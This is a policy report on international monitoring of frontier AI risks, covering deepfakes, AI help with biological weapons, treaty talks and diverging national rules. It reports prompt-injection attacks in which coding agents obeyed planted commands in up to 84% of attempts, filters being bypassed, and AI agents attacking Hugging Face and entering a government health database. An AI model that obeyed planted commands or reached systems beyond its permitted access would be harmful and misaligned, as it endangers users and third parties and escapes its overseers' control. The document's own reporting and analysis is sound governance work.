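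Grok runs on company servers, so X could change it for everyone at once, and the Commission could order the company to keep its records. Neither is possible with models that people download and run themselves. The developer has no record of how they are used, and offenders can retrain them on abuse images. The UN Panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse of such models as "almost none". If stricter rules for chatbots drive offenders to downloadable models, company records will show less misuse while the harm continues.

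Many victims also never report what happened. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken offline, had received 420 reports of faked or altered images by October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The UN Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different countries, but the gap is so large that victims probably report only a small share of cases.

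Under-reporting also varies by country. CIVICUS's *Future-proofing elections against deepfake disinformation* suggests that some elections have no recorded use of generative AI because fewer journalists cover them, fewer people are online, or the state restricts speech. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* describes a count in which the United States had 47% of the world's deepfake incidents. Americans may well be frequent targets, but English-language incidents are also the easiest for researchers to find. A review that ranked countries by these numbers could send help to the places that already have the most journalists and researchers watching.

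A count of deepfakes would miss harm that doesn't involve a fake. Once people know that convincing forgeries exist, a guilty person can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the *liar's dividend*. The IWF reports that some offenders use this defence against real evidence of child abuse. In Britain's 2024 election, a candidate had to state publicly that he was "not AI" after his edited campaign photograph raised doubts about whether he was real.

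### When a model can see and move

Adding a camera or a robotic arm to a general-purpose model can change risks other than forged images. The UN Panel describes attacks that plant a harmful command in documentation or code that an AI coding agent will read. Popular agents carried out such commands in up to 84% of attempts. A robot that can read might find such a command on a label or a poster and could injure someone by obeying it.

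The Panel says little about robots, but it argues that evaluators should test the whole system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. A model that refuses in writing to hurt anyone may still fail to detect a hand in the way of the robot it controls. People on a factory floor would see the resulting injury, but their employer might record it as an ordinary workplace accident, so it would not be counted as an AI incident.

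## Who watches for AI that could help make biological weapons?

No international body does all the monitoring for AI that could help make biological weapons. Companies test their chatbots, researchers rate specialised biology models, and health officials watch for outbreaks. The treaty that bans biological weapons, however, has no standing group of scientists to follow what AI can do. Regulators acted on sexual deepfakes after people had seen the images. Waiting for visible harm would be far too late in biology, because the first public sign of an attack could be people falling ill.

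A general-purpose chatbot could help a novice do what trained biologists can already do, while a specialised tool trained on biological data could help an expert design something that nobody could have designed before. Chatbots usually run on a company's servers, where the company can filter questions and answers, but anyone can download most of the specialised tools for free.

AI agents are bringing the two concerns together, because a novice can ask one to run an expert's tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that in tests agents can already choose and start to operate several biological tools. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier agents make these tools to use, and the effect on the overall risk is unclear.

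### Can a chatbot teach a novice?

AI does very well on written tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether beginners could use that kind of knowledge in computer-based tasks. Those with only internet access were right about 5% of the time, and those who also had AI were right more than 17% of the time. Accuracy therefore rose a little more than threefold. The study describes the increase as 4.16 times more accurate because it uses a ratio of odds. AI made no real difference on one test, which asked for long written answers about virology.

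Laboratory work is a harder test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public trial of its kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that imitate the process of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

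Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But about 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

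The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

An international review would have reported a large effect if it had relied on written tests, and a small effect or none if it had relied on this trial. The trial is better evidence about laboratory work, but it doesn't show that there is no danger. So few people finished the core tasks that AI could have doubled the success rate without the researchers being able to tell. A determined attacker might also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks, but would first have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied.

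The trial was also slow. It began in June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By December 2026, the models were well over a year old. If an international body repeated the trial for every new model, it would get good evidence, but only after most users had switched to newer models.

Experts read this evidence differently, though they disagree more about how much AI is raising the risk than about whether it is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that other experts think novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. The Key Update that the UK government published in October 2025 called the evidence "limited and contested". *Frontier AI Safety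 and Governance 2026* cites a more recent warning from an international group of experts that AI was lowering the expertise needed for misuse.

### Acting without proof

The companies had to decide on safeguards before anyone had the trial's results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its tests had not shown that the model met the company's threshold for help with weapons, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI took the same step that summer with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, which it classed as "High capability" as a precaution, though it had no "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added its safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert mentioned earlier.

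The stricter safeguards include filters on users' questions and the models' answers. Anthropic and OpenAI also tightened security to prevent theft of the models. Filters can hinder legitimate research, but a pandemic would do far more harm, so even a low probability of danger can justify them.

This is one of the better examples of a threshold working as early warning, because the companies responded to uncertainty before anyone was known to have been harmed. The weakness is that each company wrote its own threshold and ran its own tests. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers current governance too dependent on voluntary restraint and notes that the companies' policies follow no common standard. Researchers have also found ways past the filters. If another developer releases an equally capable model for download, users can remove its safeguards, and the first three companies'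 precautions will not prevent its misuse.

### Tools for specialists

Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. The figure comes from an index that RAND, an American research institute, compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the researchers assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools and rated 13 of them "Red", meaning of high concern.

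The rating combines what a tool can do with how easily people can get it, so the share rated Red is not the share of tools that could produce a weapon. The rating also does not cover the many less advanced tools. Eight of the 13 tools rated Red (61.5%) were fully open source.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a much wider count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The same analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers were not restricting the more dangerous tools more tightly. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools, or about 11, had any safeguards.

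The tools have limits. Researchers have used one to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, but it infects bacteria rather than people. Designs often fail when someone makes them, so laboratory skill still matters. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND study on safeguards, said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about those of the drug industry, which companies already keep to themselves.

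One advantage of openness for early warning is that anyone can examine a public tool without the developer's permission, much as ozone scientists could sample the air from an island. RAND is following up its index with an observatory for such tools. In *Global Risk Index*, a presentation of that work, Zakaria (2026) calls for structured monitoring. But an observatory at a research institute has no mandate from governments. The EU's qualified alerts won't fill this gap, because they concern general-purpose models and most of these tools are too specialised to count as general-purpose.

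### Where the mandates leave gaps

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the malicious use of biological and chemical technology by non-State actors. It accepted that AI was lowering the expertise needed, but left open the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Because the Panel's mandate excludes military AI, it can study how a terrorist group might use a tool but not how an army might use it.

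The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans all biological agents except those held for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that suit those purposes. This wording covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, so a biological weapon designed with AI is already illegal. But the Convention has no way to check that its members comply, and its main reviews take place about every five years. The last one was in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT was released.

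| Body or arrangement | What it could notice | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Published evidence of misuse by individuals and groups | Military programmes |
| Safety Report | Published tests of chatbots and biological tools | Classified evidence |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Whatever its members choose to raise | Violations that members hide |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | An unusual outbreak, whatever its cause | Preparations before anyone is ill |
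| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Banned work on chemicals and some toxins | Work on viruses and bacteria |
| DNA suppliers | A suspicious order | Orders from suppliers that don't screen |

WHO's outbreak rules apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks, which is useful because it may be unclear at first which kind an outbreak is. The rules can limit the damage from an attack but do not reveal that AI has made one easier. WHO's members are still negotiating a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) says the system would support a faster response to future pandemics.

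The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspectors and a scientific advisory board, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, fall under both that convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW could assess AI tools that design them. It would have plenty to do, since Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators had paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

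Screening DNA orders comes closest to catching an attempt in progress. A supplier that makes DNA to order compares the request with sequences of known dangerous agents and checks who the customer is. This works whether or not the customer used AI, but the Belfer Center points out that some suppliers don't screen. International reviewers are also unlikely to see flagged orders, because no treaty requires suppliers to report them.

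### The treaty without scientists

Governments have been trying to strengthen the Convention for decades. Talks on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and broke down in 2001. The 2022 Review Conference set up a working group to recommend how to create two permanent mechanisms, one for advice on science and technology and one for international cooperation. The conference encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but the group missed that date.

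CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, describes the proposed science mechanism. The mechanism would have a large Review Group of experts from member countries, a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 people, and temporary working groups on particular topics. The experts would serve as individuals and declare conflicts of interest.

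In August 2026 the delegates agreed that the Review Group should report every year and produce a compilation for each Review Conference, which is held every five years. This would give the Convention a standing review cycle about as long as the UN Panel's.

The mechanism would be slower to react to an event. A temporary working group would need 60 days' notice, though its members could agree to meet sooner. An earlier draft allowed for an "emergency meeting", but keeping that phrase would have started a debate about what counts as an emergency. In February, delegates disagreed about who could set up such a group. If only a Review Conference could do so, it might take up to five years to set up a group on a new danger. One alternative was to let a group go ahead unless a government objected, which would be quicker but would let any government block it.

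#### What held up agreement

The working group decides by consensus, so a single country can block the result. Guthrie reports that delegates had agreed on about 60% of the text when the February session opened and 75% when it closed. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the share at 93.5% after the August session, including passages that delegates had agreed only informally. These percentages make the talks look closer to success than they were, because all agreement is provisional until the group adopts the whole document, and the chair, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer, had warned that the last parts might be the hardest.

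The remaining dispute was about procedure and trade, with very little about science. Delegates disagreed over whether the new bodies should decide by consensus, and whether the Convention's annual meeting could take decisions or must leave them to the Review Conference. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporting countries want the final say over sales that might contribute to a weapon. Many delegates expect the science and cooperation mechanisms to advance together, so an old dispute over sanctions can delay advice about AI.

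According to Guthrie, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected to the draft's overall direction. The United States opposed references to fair geographical and gender representation among the experts, and it objected to letting donors that are not members of the treaty, such as the EU, help pay for the cooperation mechanism.

Staff turnover made agreement harder too. Before the 2022 conference, many diplomats had learned how scientific advice works. Guthrie thought perhaps only a handful of those in the room in February 2026 had been through that preparation.

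The General Assembly outvoted the United States to appoint the UN Panel's members, but under the working group's consensus rule, the US objection alone would have blocked the appointments. Consensus can make a body's findings harder to dismiss, as at the IPCC, but requiring it has left the Convention without a scientific body for years.

#### December 2026

The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December and had five working days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates in a video message that AI and other advances were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain.

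Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reported that some delegates were already wondering whether to move the work to another treaty, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

Even after an agreement in December, the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 would have to act on the working group's report to create the science mechanism. The Convention's annual meeting, on 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of that conference. Meyer wanted the conference to be able to put parts of the package into effect immediately, because a slower process might have to wait for the next conference in 2032. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological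 threats, adds that new mechanisms will matter only if governments give them money, expertise and political support.

### When a warning is itself dangerous

An *information hazard* is information that may do harm when people share it. People therefore have good reasons to withhold some evidence about AI and biological weapons, which is partly why the public evidence is thin and which limits what international bodies see. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who test whether AI helps with weapons, or publish the results, might inadvertently break national security laws or the weapons treaties. Many therefore test harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones, as Hong and colleagues did. Developers withhold some results entirely, and governments classify much of what they know about use by other states.

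The case against a public warning is that an attacker may learn from it what is possible, which tool to use or which obstacle remains. A list of the 13 tools that RAND rated Red would help regulators decide where to look first, but it would also spare an attacker the work of finding them. This information could stay useful to attackers for longer than news of a software flaw, because a company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

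Governments can act without most of the dangerous details. A health ministry needs to know how likely an attack has become, how bad it could be and which precautions would help, but not how to carry one out. In 2025, AI companies warned publicly that chatbots might soon help novices make biological weapons, without explaining how. The risk of helping an attacker is a much stronger reason to leave out technical details than to give no warning at all.

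Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. If a laboratory trial had not been published, governments would have had little evidence to weigh against the alarming results of written tests. A company could call evidence hazardous to avoid embarrassment. A university team unaware of a danger might publish a tool that made it worse.

A confidential channel for a small group of cleared readers could reduce this conflict, as it could with companies' secrets, but it is hard to decide whom to clear. The Convention's proposed science bodies would meet in private, but governments would nominate their experts, so a government with a secret weapons programme could nominate one. National testing institutes are a safer choice for the most sensitive details, since some already test unreleased models. But most countries have no such institute and would have to rely on warnings without being able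 to examine the evidence.

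## Can a shared warning coordinate governments before their rules diverge?

International reviews have given governments some common vocabulary for the risks of frontier AI, but so far they have done little to align governments' rules. Most of the main rules are older than the UN Panel's first report. The most urgent warnings of 2026 also bypassed the reviews and reached a few companies and governments first.

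### What a developer must do

The table compares what five sets of rules require of a developer before and after it releases a frontier model. They are the EU's AI Act, a US presidential order of June 2026, California's SB 53, China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026.

| Rules | Which models | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
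| European Union | Presumed to include those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Keep assessing risks; report serious incidents |
| United States (federal order) | Models that agencies designate in a classified process | Nothing compulsory; developers may give the government up to 30 days' access | No general duty |
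| California | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on the model; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| China | Services for the public that can influence opinion | Carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm | Remove illegal content, correct the model and tell the authorities |
| South Korea | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Monitor and respond to safety incidents; send the results to a ministry |

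Suppose testers find, a month before release, that a model can take over a city's water pumps. In Europe and South Korea, the company has to assess and reduce the risk. In California, a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but the law doesn't stop the release. Under the federal order, the company can choose whether to show the model to the government. The Chinese assessment focuses on the content a service produces, so it might not cover the threat to the pumps.

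The thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is subject to the EU's strictest duties but is below the Californian and South Korean thresholds.

A developer can handle most of these differences by meeting the most demanding requirement on each point, which satisfies all five sets of rules. Regulatory divergence in the strict sense arises when one government forbids what another demands. For example, the European Commission can require access to a model on the EU market, and an American export control could make it illegal for the developer to provide that access.

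The June order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A foreign regulator that had read only the order would have badly misjudged American policy.

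China issued its measures in 2023, the EU adopted its Act in 2024, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The UN Panel's first report came out in July 2026, too late to prevent divergence between the original versions of these rules. It can still influence revisions, which governments do make. The EU, for example, has just postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. But the Panel is trying to bring together rules that already exist, which is harder than influencing a first draft.

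### From shared evidence to shared rules

The case for a periodic review assumes that governments that read the same evidence will come to a similar view of the risk, and that this similar view will lead them to choose compatible rules. Both assumptions are plausible, but either could be wrong.

#### Do governments see the same evidence?

The reviews probably help governments with the least expertise the most, because a free and careful summary is a large improvement for a ministry with no evaluators. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Urvashi Aneja, who directs a research studio in Goa, told a session of the Global Dialogue that "lack of oversight capacity" was one of the least-discussed divides in AI, according to eTrade for all, a development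 partnership led by the UN's trade body.

The governments closest to the developers see much more. The US testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Tanner and colleagues say it's unclear whether these evaluations will connect to the access that developers grant under the June order. Either way, the US government can examine a model months before the UN Panel reads about it.

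Governments also share little of what they know with one another. The World Internet Conference studied 24 countries and found that cross-border exchange of risk information and joint exercises were among the most evident gaps. A common report therefore raises the minimum every government knows, but the best-informed governments still know much more.

#### Do they come to the same view?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the Panel's report on the day it appeared by telling governments "do not wait", as quoted in UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue.

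Attendance was good. Delegations from 163 countries came, with more than 60 ministers among over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office, sets out:

- AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access.
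- Persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These statements are reasonable, but they could have been written before the Panel existed. None is about testing frontier models, reporting incidents or keeping control of agents, the subjects of the Panel's most urgent warnings.

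The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, suggest why. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. These answers show that many governments came to Geneva more concerned with capacity-building than with safety. But governments gave them before the Panel's report came out, so they don't show that anyone read its warnings and dismissed them.

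Costa Rica made a more specific proposal in the meeting's session on safe AI. It called for "minimal viable interoperability", including in incident reporting, before the next Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the session. The deadline would be 3 May 2027, when the second Dialogue opens in New York. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after the New York meeting. The co-chairs for that meeting, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, took up the job only on 16 October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

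##### The Security Council

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gave governments something more concrete to discuss. On 23 September, two days after the Panel released its brief on the attack, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

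Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Bengio told the Council "the dangers are real and imminent". He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for much the same, plus secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new threats. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

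The scientist and the company heads broadly agreed on what to do, but the governments did not. France's foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary stressed transparency from companies and better protection against accidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Shang reported that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls. The United States and Russia each hold a veto, so binding rules from the Council look very unlikely.

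##### Four positions

The United States has objected more consistently to international control of frontier AI than to government intervention, so its opposition does not show that it thinks the technology is safe. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that President Trump has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". But his administration had pulled two models from the market three months earlier. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) describes how Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework in June and offered partnerships among free-market economies instead. That month, 34 other countries joined the United States in signing a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach.

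China says it wants more international governance, and the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Beijing doesn't oppose oversight within the UN. China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the chair's statement from that month's Shanghai conference called for stronger safeguards for frontier models. Experts at a closed meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined the organisation, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments.

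The European Union comes closest to endorsing the theory behind the UN Panel. Tanner and colleagues report that its representative in Geneva argued that governments need trustworthy, independent science to build on, and warned them against competing to have the weakest rules. But the EU postponed some of its own rules that same summer and joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and AI supply chains.

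Developing countries mostly want the means to build and govern AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China. A government that depends on foreign models may well accept every finding about agents and still spend the only money it has available on computers or teachers. China seems to understand these priorities. Its ambassador devoted a speech in Geneva to bridging AI divides, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

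#### Would a shared view produce compatible rules?

Even governments that agree completely about a danger may not act on it together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to purely domestic rules: AI harms cross borders, checking compliance requires cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global, and competition could lead states to neglect safety.

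A simple model shows how competition can make a shared warning ineffective. Two countries each decide whether to release a risky AI model. A country that releases alone gains €10 billion from its lead, and the other loses €10 billion. If both release, neither has a lead. Each release also causes expected damage of D to each country.

| Expected damage per release (D) | Both hold back | Release alone | Hold back alone | Both release |
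|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | 0 | +8 | −12 | −4 |
| €6 billion | 0 | +4 | −16 | −12 |
| €12 billion | 0 | −2 | −22 | −24 |

(Each figure is one country's result in billions of euros.)

Suppose a review persuades both governments that D is €6 billion instead of €2 billion. Both now expect to lose €12 billion if they both release, three times as much as before. But each still does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both still release. The warning changes their decisions by itself only if D exceeds the €10 billion advantage. Below that, they need an agreement and a way to check that the other side is keeping it.

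Real governments have more choices than the model allows, and they can't confidently estimate D. Still, the model explains how the US and Chinese governments could take the risks seriously and keep racing. A review helps most on questions where no government gains by differing from the others, such as how to define an incident.

Values and legal traditions can also keep countries' rules different. China's 2023 measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A similar American law would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, and no finding about how persuasive chatbots are would change that.

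Dozens of governments can agree on a general text. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit, for which the second Safety Report had been prepared. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

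#### Where a review has reached the law

The evidence for the reviews is better in national law. California's incident-reporting provisions cover four categories of risk and draw partly on the Safety Report, according to participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise. The governor signed the law, SB 53, eight months after the report's first edition came out, which is quick for legislation. The same participants said the report's main categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and are influencing how China tracks risks.

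The participants spoke anonymously, and the summary doesn't identify the Chinese provisions, so this is weaker evidence than a citation in the law itself. But if they are right, two governments with very different politics have adopted the same way of sorting AI risks. That should make their incidents easier to compare, though they may respond to them quite differently.

No comparable example is known for the UN Panel. Its first report was only five months old in December 2026, so the lack of an example is weak evidence about its eventual influence.

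The borrowing also suggests that a review is most likely to influence a law when a legislature is already writing one and needs definitions. California's law also drew on a report on frontier AI that the state had commissioned itself. The Safety Report would probably have had no effect there if nobody in California had wanted a law.

### Three warnings that took national routes

A review takes months or years. In three cases in 2026, a developer or government had information that others might have needed within days, and each time the information went through private or national channels.

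| Case | First to know | Next | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Selected organisations with early access; Britain's testing institute | Learned of the model from public announcements |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June | Anthropic and the US government | – | Users worldwide lost access |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | The US government, which briefed Britain | Learned from public statements, without the technical details |

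In April, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for a general release. It gave access to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. This early warning went to people who could fix the problem, but a private company chose them. Hospitals and waterworks in countries without a large software industry had to rely on others to make repairs in time.

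The UN Panel played no part in this, though its July report observed that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. A review can record such a decision and compare it with others, but it can't make a company widen the list.

#### A withdrawal without an assessment

In June, by contrast, a government acted first and other countries felt the effects at once. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of America's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days. They returned on 1 July, the day the UN Panel published its first report. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6.

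Allies could infer from the withdrawal that Washington was worried. But a foreign regulator couldn't use the export-control order to judge whether similar models from other developers were dangerous, because it wasn't a risk assessment. Many governments concluded from the episode that Washington could cut off their access, and Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica were seeking reassurance about this.

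A government that fears losing access to American models has a reason to invest in its own or turn to Chinese ones. Some firms were already turning to Chinese models. The action may have reduced an immediate danger, but it also gave other countries a reason to move further from American rules.

#### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

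The warning had already begun to spread. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It is unclear which other governments, if any, received a briefing before the public announcement.

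There are good reasons to keep the method secret, as with biological weapons. The public does not need to know the method to follow the most useful advice, which is to switch to the newer standards sooner.

The choice of the first recipient is harder to defend to other countries. The National Security Agency protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it could use the same discovery for either purpose. A government that wasn't included can't tell how long Washington had the information or how it used it. The countries with the least reason to trust the United States are therefore the least likely to accept its assurance that the threat isn't immediate.

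Incomplete information also causes market losses. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A bank in Nairobi or Jakarta that read the joint statement would have known to upgrade its systems, but not which to upgrade first.

#### A line between Washington and Beijing

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that after President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two leading AI powers announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November. The announcement came two days after Kratsios warned the Security Council against global governance. The United States is evidently willing to discuss AI dangers with a rival if the arrangement is bilateral and limited.

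The published terms lack detail. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, and the American text uses "SI", for superintelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". More importantly, both texts promise a channel for *incidents*, but before the summit officials had discussed "early warnings of potential threats", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A dangerous ability that a developer finds in testing, before any harm, might not count as an incident. The channel would then exclude the discovery about the waterworks pumps, and perhaps the December findings.

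Such a channel could still prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, but it covers only two countries. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A third country in that position has no comparable channel to the American or Chinese government and needs another way to find out what happened and warn the next target.

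### The case for letting rules differ

Differences between governments' rules can also be useful. Nobody knows which rules for frontier AI work best, and governments that try different ones can learn from the results. If every country had adopted the same rule in 2023, they would have nothing to compare it with.

Thresholds based on computing power show the danger of early harmonisation. Scholefield and colleagues found international proposals that would start strict oversight at levels from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or 300 times the lowest threshold. A treaty with that threshold would have covered GPT-3, although it is harmless by today's standards, and would have occupied inspectors with many similar models.

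Even a threshold that was right at first would go out of date. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and some researchers would revise the threshold every couple of months. Experts also disagree over whether to count only the computing power used in initial training or to include what developers use later to improve and run the model. That question became much more important with reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer. One country can correct a poor definition fairly quickly, but correcting one in a treaty that needs every member's consent might take years, unless the treaty has something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure.

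Different laws don't always prevent a common response. When Grok produced sexual images of real people, regulators on several continents acted within weeks under laws they had never harmonised.

But unlike most policy experiments, experiments with frontier AI can harm people outside the country that runs them. A poor school curriculum harms a country's own pupils, but if the country lets a developer test agents on a badly isolated network, the victims may be abroad. Hugging Face's customers, for example, could have been anywhere. Because the country doesn't suffer all the harm from its experiment, it has too little reason to be careful.

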